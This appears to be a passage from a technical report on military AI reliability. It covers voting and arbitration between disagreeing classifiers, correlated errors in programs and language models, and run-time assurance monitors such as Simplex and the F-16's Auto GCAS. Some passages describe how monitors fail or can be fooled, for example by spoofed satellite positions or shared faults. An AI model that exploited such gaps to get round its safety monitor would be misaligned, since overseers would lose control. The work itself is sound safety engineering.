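The crew can use the base rate to estimate how likely a disputed contact is to be hostile. Suppose a second classifier joins the one on the notional coast, with the same 95% recall and 1% rate of false flags, and its errors are independent of the first's for both hostile and harmless vessels. Among 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are hostile, exactly one of the two classifiers will flag an average of 9.5 hostile vessels and 196 harmless ones. A disputed contact has a 4.6% chance of being hostile, far below the 49% for a flagged contact when only one classifier is in use, but well above the 1% for an average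 contact. Under the costs used earlier for deferral, a disputed contact would go to a person.

### Rules for settling it

A majority vote needs at least three sources of similar quality whose errors are mostly independent. If three models err independently, each at rate *e*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 3 errors in 10,000 contacts, compared with 100 for a single model.

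A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone could not show which one.

Weighting gives better sources more influence. A standard weight for a source that is right with probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds,

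*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A model that is right 99% of the time gets a weight of 4.60, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. The better model therefore narrowly outweighs two of the weaker ones, whose weights add up to 4.39. Two models that are right 95% of the time would outweigh the 99% model, with a combined weight of 5.89. These weights assume that errors are independent and that the measured accuracy still holds. A camera's weight from clear-weather tests is far too high in fog, so testers should measure reliability separately for each condition.

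With two sources and two labels, this kind of weighting gives precedence to the more accurate source. If a camera model errs 1% of the time and a radar model errs 5% of the time, independently, the camera is right in 84% of their disagreements. Designers can make precedence depend on conditions, for example by putting the camera first by day and the radar first in fog. Precedence is fast and easy to explain, but an enemy who learns the rule needs to deceive only the preferred source.

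Collecting another observation is often the best choice when there is time. For example, a third classifier of the same quality, with independent errors, could examine the disputed contact above. If it flags the contact, the chance that the contact is hostile rises from 4.6% to 82%. If it does not, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The new observation has to avoid whatever caused the first error, so another picture from the same camera in the same haze will add little.

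A system can also take the least harmful action without deciding which source is right. Knight and Leveson describe railway equipment around Gothenburg, Sweden, that used two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed, which delayed trains but usually kept them safe. The A310 could disconnect its flap control because its crew had backup procedures for landing. This approach works only where a safe action exists, and a warship under attack may not have one.

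The remaining option is to pass the case to a person, who needs time and more information than the two conflicting labels. An officer who sees only "hostile" beside "harmless" is no better able to resolve the conflict than the software, so the display should include the images, the radar track and the age of any records used. A system could also apply these rules in sequence, seeking another observation until a deadline, then asking an officer, and taking the least harmful action if nobody answers.

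### The costs of acting and waiting

Let *h* be the probability that a contact is hostile, *A* the cost of attacking a harmless one and *D* the cost of failing to stop a hostile one. If there is no time for more information, attacking has the lower expected cost when

*h* > *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Operators rarely face that choice with a surveillance alert. Suppose two models disagree about a slow boat 40 kilometres offshore. Sending a drone for a closer look might take ten minutes, during which the boat can do little harm. The sensible default is to keep watching and collect another observation, even if the boat is quite likely to be hostile.

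A missile 10 kilometres from a ship and approaching at 300 metres per second will arrive in 33 seconds. If a review takes 40 seconds, waiting for it is the same as deciding not to fire. Suppose losing the ship would be 1,000 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, and a false alarm would waste only the interceptor. The ship should then fire when the chance of a real missile exceeds 0.1%, so a disagreement between sensors is a reason to fire.

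The threshold for firing is higher if the contact might be an airliner. It rises to 50% if shooting down an airliner would be as bad as losing the ship, and to 67% if it would be twice as bad. Holding fire may then be the better default, even though time is short. The crew can still take steps that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as turning the ship, launching decoys and preparing the interceptor.

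Commanders therefore have to set the default for each situation before a disagreement occurs. In the anti-missile problem that Knight and Leveson used in their experiment, the launch button stayed locked unless all the relevant conditions were met. That default suits a quiet border, where a mistaken launch is the greater danger. During a missile attack, it could leave a city undefended because one program made a mistake.

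### When the sensors that agree are wrong

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in France during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. It had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the French investigators' final report, explains that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, probably without covering the sensors properly. Water entered at least two of the sensors and froze at about 32,000 feet, leaving two stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, normal angles for cruising. *Information Sheet I*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), confirms that they did not move again.

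The crew later slowed the aircraft to check its automatic protections against stalling. The blocked sensors kept the protections from activating. The third sensor still worked and triggered a stall warning, but by then the aircraft was flying at only 99 knots with its nose 18.6 degrees up. A rule that takes the middle of three readings would have given 4.2 degrees, however high the third reading went. The agreement between the two frozen sensors was poor evidence that their readings were correct, because the same rinse had affected both.

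Passing control to the crew did not save the aircraft. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, its airspeed readings diverged. The flight control system registered a failure of all three air data computers and switched to a mode without automatic trim. The pilots received a message to trim by hand but did not do so, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning. The accident had other causes too. The crew began the low-speed check at about 4,000 feet, although the Airbus manual set a minimum of about 10,000, and they had no specific training for such flights.

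Sensors can also all agree and still be wrong. Eielson Air Force Base's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash* describes an accident on 28 January 2025 in which ice formed inside an F-35A's main landing gear. All the valid weight-on-wheels sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, so its software switched to the controls used on the ground while it was still flying, and the pilot had to eject. Voting among those sensors could not have caught the error, but comparing their readings with altitude or airspeed might have.

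### Errors that raise no alarm

Suppose two models each label 10,000 contacts as hostile or harmless, and each is wrong about 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about the same contact is *p*², or 1 in 10,000. The correlation ρ measures how far their errors depart from independence, and runs here from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical errors):

ρ = [P(both wrong) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

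Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If each model has an error rate *p* of 0.01 and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.3, the probability that both are wrong on the same contact is 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 31 in 10,000. Each model makes 100 errors over 10,000 contacts, so each is wrong alone on about 69, and the two visibly disagree on about 139.

| Correlation | Both wrong, no alarm | Visible disagreements |
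|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 198 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 178 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 139 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 79 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

None of the 31 shared errors raises an alarm, because both models give the same wrong label. At this correlation, when the models agree, their label is wrong 0.3% of the time. That is about a third of the error rate of one model, but thirty times the rate expected if the models' errors were independent.

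As the correlation in the table rises from 0 to 0.6, disagreements fall from 198 to 79, but hidden errors rise from 1 to 60. People monitoring these systems could therefore mistake the drop in disagreements for an improvement.

If testers know each model's error rate, they can estimate how many errors the two models share, even though shared errors cause no disagreement. Each disagreement is an error by one model, so the number of shared errors is the number of errors per model minus half the number of disagreements. With 100 errors per model and 139 disagreements, the models share about 31 errors. But if bad weather has doubled both error rates without anyone noticing, testers who see the same 139 disagreements would still estimate 31 shared errors when there are about 130.

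Adding a third model and taking a vote helps less than independence suggests. The result depends on how often all three err together, which the correlation between pairs does not determine. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), on stock-market predictions by language models, uses a model in which some cases are harder than others for every voter, and the voters err independently once the difficulty is fixed. On that assumption, the chance that a majority of three is wrong is

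[*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*)] × [3 − ρ − 2*e*(1 − ρ)] / (1 + ρ).

If three models each have a 1% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, a majority vote is wrong on about 63 contacts in 10,000, compared with 100 for one model and 3 for three independent models. On about 14 of the 63, all three models are wrong, so there is no disagreement for anyone to notice. On the other 49, two wrong models outvote the right one. A vote among an unlimited number of such models would still be wrong on about 33 contacts. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar minimum from a different mathematical model of correlation.

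### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Engineers relied on redundant components to fail independently long before machine learning. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a vote among the results. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the specification for a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Earlier researchers had used the same problem, so Knight and Leveson could correct known ambiguities in the specification. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before acceptance.

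The 27 accepted programs then ran on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed 2,297 times and the one from California failed 936 times. If they had failed independently, they would have failed together about twice. They actually failed together 325 times, a correlation of about 0.22. Some parts of the problem misled the students in the same way, although they had not copied from each other. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer's precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points can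 form a straight line in two ways.

Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately.

Forty years later, the main result held up when AI coding agents wrote the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the agents the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with a predicted 115. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the problem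 called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and 68% of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and a vote easily removes an error that only one program makes. Voting was much less effective against the mistake that programs shared, and the worst trio still failed 419 times.

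Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

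Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that programs fail independently. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a million cases takes about three million trials without a joint failure. Showing that a single program fails that rarely takes just as many trials.

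### Shared errors in language and vision models

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing two old models with two better ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that goes unnoticed because the models agree. In the more recent test on Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

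Kohli's panel of nine models came from seven families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.33 to 0.39 on three sets of questions. The 0.3 in the coastal example is therefore plausible for language models, though nobody should assume that it carries over to ship classifiers. Correlation reduces the number of independent votes that *k* models are worth to

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

Nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. As the panel grows, this figure approaches 1/ρ, so with that correlation no panel could be worth more than about 2.6 votes. The formula is based on the variance of the average vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains that this variance stops shrinking towards zero when errors are correlated.

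On the main set of questions, Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a more elaborate statistical method, narrowed such gaps by at most 11%. Even unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, so a panel would probably do better on ordinary ones. But question difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

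The correlation can be much higher. *Unanimously Bullish* found a correlation of 0.96 between Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in whether they were right about a share price, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

Models that interpret images have the same problem. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families, with five from a single family. On one set of questions, the 17 models were worth about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the weighted vote was wrong, partly because related models made the same error.

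Bugaud tried giving each family one vote. This raised accuracy on those misleading questions from 0% to 26% but lowered it from 91.7% to 90.2% on a much larger group of easy ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Giving more weight to stronger families improved overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. A navy with five versions of one classifier and one unrelated model should therefore not give all six equal votes, but counting the unrelated model as much as the other five together can also lower accuracy if that model is poor.

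### Building in diversity and paying for it

Versions of a system that differ only in superficial features still make many of the same errors. Ron and colleagues found that, in 81 of 146 comparable pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different coding agents helped a little, lowering the share of comparable pairs with identical failures from 65% to 55%. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, models with different developers and designs still shared about 40% of their wrong answers, compared with 13% expected by chance.

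Different sensors should help more, because they fail for different physical reasons. Fog can blind a camera while a suitable radar still works, and jamming can disable the radar without affecting the camera. The benefit disappears if both sensors feed a classifier that checks its answer against the same ship register. Developers also need separate training data labelled by different people, or both models may learn from the same mislabelled trawlers. Using a different method can also help, because a simple rule about speed and course would probably fail on different vessels than a neural network that examines images.

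Using separate suppliers helps only if they work independently. Two contractors may buy the same satellite images or adapt the same base model, so a contract should require them to disclose their image sources and base models. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers plan for diversity by looking for causes that could disable several components together and changing the design to remove them. For the coastal system, engineers could list every shared input, including the register, power supply and clock, and test what happens when each one fails.

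Diversity often means accepting a less accurate second source. Suppose the first model errs on 1% of contacts, and the navy can pair it with a similar model, which also errs on 1% with a correlation of 0.3, or with a different one that errs on 3% independently. Over 10,000 contacts, the similar model leaves 31 shared errors and 139 disagreements, while the different one leaves 3 shared errors and 394 disagreements. Avoiding 28 shared errors is probably worth settling 255 more disagreements if each shared error could mean an attack on a fishing boat and each disagreement takes a few minutes to settle. A small crew facing hundreds of fast contacts might not be able to handle the extra disagreements.

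Cost also limits redundancy. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that *N* independent versions have traditionally cost around *N* times as much as one, but that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Language models do less to reduce the cost of a second radar, another set of labelled images or live trials. A second system also takes up space, power and maintenance time on a patrol boat. Knight and Leveson expected most projects to duplicate only their most critical functions, which is also a sensible limit for military AI.

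### Where public military rules are missing

No public American, British or NATO document appears to set a general rule for what a crew should do when two AI models, or a model and a sensor, disagree. The differential testing in the Department of Defense manual helps testers find faults before fielding, but it is not a method for a watch officer to decide which label to act on. Armed forces may have such rules in classified orders or in the manuals for particular weapons.

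A public rule could be useful without revealing any weapon's settings. It could require each programme to state what counts as a disagreement, which default applies in each situation, how long the system may wait and who can change the default. It could also require testers to report how often the sources are wrong together, which separate accuracy figures cannot show. In the coastal example, the same 1% error rates could produce anywhere from 1 to 100 hidden errors.

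AI agents can also conflict in ways that none of the voting rules cover. Richard and colleagues warn that outputs that are valid separately may conflict when a system combines them. For example, one agent might assign a patrol boat to guard the harbour while another assigns it to escort a tanker. The plans may both be free of mistakes, so checking their accuracy will not resolve the conflict. The commander has to decide whether the harbour or the tanker matters more.

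## Automatic switching to simple backup systems

Run-time assurance limits the harm from a wrong answer, whereas voting and arbitration are ways of finding the right one. A simple monitor checks a complex controller in operation and switches to a backup when a safety limit is near. This can work without anyone knowing why the AI failed. The safety trips that protected the X-62A in the dogfighting trials worked this way.

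### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known version of automatic switching in 2001. The design, called Simplex, has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple, verified backup, a monitor, and a switch. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

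Suppose, for example, that a fast new program sorts a list of names but may contain bugs. A short checker confirms that the output is in order and that no names have been lost or added. If the check fails, or the program takes too long, the system discards the output and sorts the original list with bubble sort, a slow method simple enough to prove correct. The final list is correct whatever the new program does, and the worst outcome is a delay. This approach works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

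In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo says that spreading a development budget over several diverse versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on how the versions fit together. A simple, reliable core that performs the critical functions matters more than diversity. In N-version programming, every version has to do the whole job, but a Simplex backup can do much less. On a patrol drone, for example, the backup has to keep the aircraft flying and clear of obstacles, but it doesn't have to recognise ships.

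### Switching while the backup can still recover

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the drone within its safety limits, which usually means switching before the drone reaches one. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable set, which contains every state (position, speed, attitude and so on) from which the backup can bring the drone to safety without breaking a limit on the way.

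Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define this set by simulating the backup. Let *h*(*x*) be the margin to the safety limit in state *x*, negative once the system has broken the limit. Let φ(θ, *x*) be the state that the backup would reach after θ seconds, starting from *x*. Finally, let *h*_b be a second margin that is zero or more only in states where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as steady level flight. For a simulation lasting *T* seconds, the recovery margin is

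*h*_I(*x*) = min { *h*_b(φ(*T*, *x*)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ *T* of *h*(φ(θ, *x*)) }.

A state is recoverable if *h*_I is zero or more, meaning the backup keeps the system within the limit throughout and brings it to a state where it can stay. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes the Simplex switching rule, which predicts the state one time step ahead under the complex controller's command. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup's command replaces it.

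Suppose a patrol drone must stay above 100 metres, and its AI has put it into a descent at *v* metres per second. The backup needs half a second to take over and can then slow the descent by 10 metres per second every second. If the descent rate stays constant during the handover, the lowest height from which the drone can recover is

100 + 0.5*v* + *v*²/20.

If the drone is descending at 40 metres per second, the switch to the backup has to start at 200 metres or higher. This allows 20 metres for the handover and 80 for the backup to stop the descent, while keeping the drone above the 100-metre limit. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, in which time the drone falls 4 metres. At 206 metres, it predicts that the drone will be at 202 metres by the next check, so it leaves the AI in control. At 202 metres, it predicts 198, which is too low, so it switches to the backup and the drone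 levels out at 102 metres. If the monitor switched only at the 100-metre limit, the drone would level out at ground level. At twice the descent rate, the switch has to start at 460 metres or higher.

The calculation ignores what the AI could do during the half-second handover, when it still controls the drone. If the AI increases the descent rate by 10 metres per second every second, the drone reaches 45 metres per second and levels out at about 80 metres, 20 metres below the limit. The designer therefore has to assume the worst command the AI could give, which raises the switching height at 40 metres per second to about 223 metres. As a result, the monitor will sometimes interrupt a dive that the AI was about to end.

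An abrupt switch can also disturb a pilot or spoil a manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues blend the two commands instead. The backup's share of control is

λ = exp(−β × max{0, *h*_I}),

where β sets how early the backup starts to intervene. Its share is close to zero far from the limit and reaches one at the edge of the recoverable set. They tested this on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot in the role that an AI might later fill. Over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force (the load on aircraft and crew in a hard turn or pull-up). In one test the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The system passed all 14 test points, although the measured g-force overshot its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to commands. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft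 as a single point flying without wind, so the flights were a necessary check on it.

Engineers disagree about how much of a backup system they must verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that focuses mainly on verifying the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Another makes no assumptions about the backup, because the system can always return to the last trajectory it computed and found safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. In a case study, its run-time checks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. This approach lets designers use a more capable backup, but the checks still need an accurate model of the aircraft and accurate data about its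 position.

### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM International first published a standard for this design, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote the standard for civil uncrewed aircraft, to give developers another way to gain approval for functions, including machine learning, that they cannot certify by the usual methods.

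The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function. An input manager, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions surround it. Developers must build these protective parts to the level of assurance the safety assessment requires. The input manager checks incoming data for invalid values and for consistency with known physics, and a recovery function may use only data that has passed these checks. This design lets developers change the complex function after approval with less repeated certification work, which suits AI models that need frequent updates.

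ASTM distinguishes the predefined bounds from the trigger threshold. The predefined bounds mark the edge of the safe state, in which the whole aircraft is within acceptable limits. The trigger threshold lies inside those bounds and is the point at which the monitor switches to the backup. For the patrol drone, the bound is 100 metres and the threshold is about 223 metres at that descent rate. After a switch, the backup may bring the drone back inside the threshold and return control to the AI, or it may hold the drone safely between the threshold and the bound. The system has failed if the drone crosses the bound.

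The standard also requires designers to calculate coverage, the conditions in which the protection works:

coverage = (states from which some backup can recover) ∩ (states in which some monitor can detect trouble).

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. If the drone's backup can recover anywhere but its monitor has terrain data only for the coast, coverage ends where the data end, and the designer must keep the system from operating beyond that point. This requirement helps military buyers, because a vendor could otherwise advertise only the backup's range.

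To keep the monitor from acting too often, ASTM says designers should set the threshold to give an acceptable false alarm rate and should prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth. One remedy is to return control to the AI only at a greater height than the one at which the backup took over. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

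### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The standard's main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. In a crewed F-16, the untrusted complex function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or may have passed out in a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics showing that flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

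The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if an automatic recovery began now, without trying to tell whether the pilot is conscious. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a NASA presentation on the flight tests, divides that path into a short delay, a roll to wings level with a 5-g pull, and a straight climb. The computer scans a stored terrain map ahead of the aircraft and keeps the highest point in each band of distance, which reduces the landscape to a single profile. It allows for errors in both the predicted path and the terrain profile. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the autopilot takes over when the path touches the profile, and the pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time.

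Engineers ranked three design rules for Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and it then saves nobody. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that earlier systems only gave warnings, were prone to false alarms, and could not help an unconscious pilot.

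To find out what counted as a nuisance, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort threshold. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the comfort threshold and the last moment when a maximum-effort recovery would still clear the ground. An automatic recovery that begins within this period avoids the ground without annoying the pilot. Previous efforts had used distance above the ground instead of time, but a given height leaves far less time in a steep, fast dive than in a shallow one.

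The time budget has to cover every error in the system. If it is 1.5 seconds, and errors in navigation, terrain data and the autopilot could together use up one second, only half a second of margin remains. If a worse terrain map added another second of error, the designers would have to accept either nuisance recoveries or some crashes. In flight tests, the team began with runs that left the crew at least four seconds to recover by hand if the system did nothing, then reduced this on selected runs to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds.

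Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn the pilots' trust. They also saw a risk of too much trust. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, and a pilot could use them to fly lower and more aggressively than before. Anyone who adds a similar monitor to an AI pilot should watch for the same effect in training, since reinforcement learning may teach the software to rely on the backup.

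Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one of the early saves came a split second before impact, during a steep strafing attack. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave the same totals, as minimums, when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

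This is probably the best operational record of any run-time assurance system in military aviation, but a success rate can't be calculated from the number of saves alone. Twelve successes without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the system fails in fewer than 22% of emergencies. The often-quoted 98% figure was a design goal based on past accidents that the system should have been able to prevent.

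### Fences, timers and interlocks

Many protective measures are simpler than Auto GCAS. A geofence keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area by measuring its distance from the boundary. The monitor has to allow for the space the aircraft needs to turn. An aircraft flying at speed *V* with bank angle φ turns in a circle of radius *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A jet at 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank needs about 2.4 kilometres, so it must start its turn at least that far from a fence it is approaching head-on. A small drone at 30 metres per second and 45 degrees needs only 92 metres.

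Lost-link rules determine what an uncrewed aircraft does when it cannot reach its operator. It might circle for two minutes in case the link returns, then fly home along a planned route. The plan needs a second step because circling is safe only while the fuel lasts. However, an enemy with a jammer could use the return-home rule to send a whole group of drones away. If the jammer also blocks satellite navigation, the drones may not find their way back.

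Time limits stop an old permission from authorising a new attack. The idea goes back at least to the Hague convention of 1907 on submarine mines, which banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or get further input from the operator.

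An interlock blocks an action until a separate condition holds. For example, a warhead may be unable to arm until it is a set distance from the launching ship. Interlocks work best as separate hardware, because if the AI's own software reports whether the condition holds, one bug can both trigger a launch and release the interlock that should block it.

These measures are easy to test and to explain to a crew. They control where, when and under whose authority a weapon acts, but a drone inside its permitted area, with a good communications link and time remaining, can still attack the wrong boat.

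### The risk that remains

The chance that an AI failure gets through a monitored backup is

P(primary fails) × [P(monitor misses) + P(monitor catches) × P(backup fails)].

Suppose the AI fails on 1% of missions, the monitor misses 10% of those failures, and the backup fails in 5% of the cases it receives. Over 100,000 missions, the AI fails 1,000 times. The monitor misses 100 of those failures and switches to the backup for the other 900, and the backup fails in 45 of them. That leaves 145 losses (0.145% of missions), about a seventh of the number without a backup. Halving the monitor's miss rate would prevent 47 or 48 more losses, compared with 22 or 23 from halving the backup's failure rate.

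The formula leaves out losses from unnecessary switches to the backup. If the monitor wrongly switches on 0.5% of the 99,000 good missions, and the backup fails after 5% of those switches too, that adds about 25 losses. At a false alarm rate above about 17%, the backup would cause more losses than it prevented, which is a good reason to rank "do no harm" first, as the designers of Auto GCAS did.

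The 10% and 5% must also hold for the AI's real failures, including those whose cause also affects the protective equipment. The second and third rows from the bottom of the table assume that one AI failure in five has such a cause.

| Arrangement | Losses per 100,000 missions |
|---|---|
| No backup | 1,000 |
| Monitor and backup fail for separate reasons | 145 |
| A shared sensor blinds the monitor in one AI failure in five | 316 |
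| A shared software fault disables the backup in one AI failure in five | 316 |
| A power fault on one mission in 1,000 disables everything | 245 |

Fault injection might still give the 145 if the injected faults disrupt only the AI. A second copy of the same software is a poor backup for a similar reason. *GURU* (2026), a design for teams of AI agents in engineering, cites experience from nuclear power, where the main worry is software faults shared by identical copies and the established defence is to use different designs.

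An F-16 accident in South Korea on 6 May 2023 had a common cause of this kind. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft partly lost electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, while climbing into cloud. The power loss corrupted its navigation data. The main attitude indicator, which shows the pilot which way is up, kept moving but gave false readings with no failure warning, and the standby indicator disagreed with it. The pilot became disoriented and ejected 710 feet above the ground.

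Auto GCAS is meant to rescue disoriented pilots, but it depended on the same navigation data and had shut down with a fault. A related function that lets pilots trigger a recovery manually had also shut down. A single power fault had therefore caused the emergency and disabled the protection against it. Shutting down was probably right, since a 5-g pull based on wrong data about which way is up could fly an aircraft into the ground. A separate attitude sensor with its own power supply might have kept the protection available.

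In December 2023, another F-16 from the same base crashed after its navigation unit failed in bad weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force releases findings on 2023 Kunsan Air Base F-16C mishap* also attributes the crash to the pilot's reliance on a standby indicator that gave contradictory readings.

An enemy who corrupts a monitor's inputs can do more harm than a power fault. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of mobile phone networks, cites a risk calculation that allows for a monitor with known rates of misses, false alarms and delays, but found no published guarantee that holds under such an attack. A monitor that misses 10% of random failures may miss every failure during one. For example, if false satellite signals shift a drone's apparent position by five kilometres, its geofence shifts by the same distance and the monitor reports no problem.

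### Extending the method to learned perception

Recent work treats more of an AI system as untrusted. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) groups perception, reasoning and planning into a single complex controller, which stays in control only while a monitor can justify it. The safe controller does not have to be as capable. In *GURU*, AI agents propose actions, a rules engine evaluates them, and the fallback is validated software such as a collision-avoidance algorithm.

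Most monitors check only whether a vehicle is about to hit something or leave its permitted area. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check that the vehicle could still finish its task after a command, which means reaching its checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and staying within its remaining budget. On a patrol drone, such a monitor could reject a detour that is safe at the moment but would leave too little fuel to return.

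The trusted parts of these designs deal with physics, routes and budgets. Published work from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to include a comparable design for deciding whether a target is hostile. A monitor can calculate whether a drone will hit a hill from its position, speed and a map, without knowing what the AI was trying to do. There is no similar calculation for distinguishing a fishing boat from a disguised attack craft. A checker that could reliably distinguish them would be a better classifier than the one it was checking, and the navy should use it instead.

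A monitor could still make partial checks. It could block an attack when the classifier's uncertainty score is high, when the contact is longer than any known attack craft, or when it lies near a protected site. If these rules missed 60% of wrong identifications and the other figures stayed the same, the residual risk would be 0.01 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05), or 0.62%. That is lower than 1% but more than four times the 0.145% above. An enemy who learned the rules could increase the risk, and the check on protected sites would depend on a complete and accurate list.

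A geographic limit can help indirectly, by raising the proportion of hostile vessels among those the classifier classifies. If the navy allowed attacks only in waters closed to civilian shipping, where perhaps one contact in ten is hostile, the share of flags that are correct on the notional coast would rise from 49% to 91%. The remaining 9% would include vessels whose crews had not heard about the closure.

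Weapons also have a recoverable set, which they usually leave at launch. Some missiles, however, can still abort in flight if ordered to. If the last chance to abort comes five seconds before impact and a second look at the target takes eight seconds, that look has to start at least 13 seconds before impact. For a weapon that cannot abort, every check has to finish before launch.

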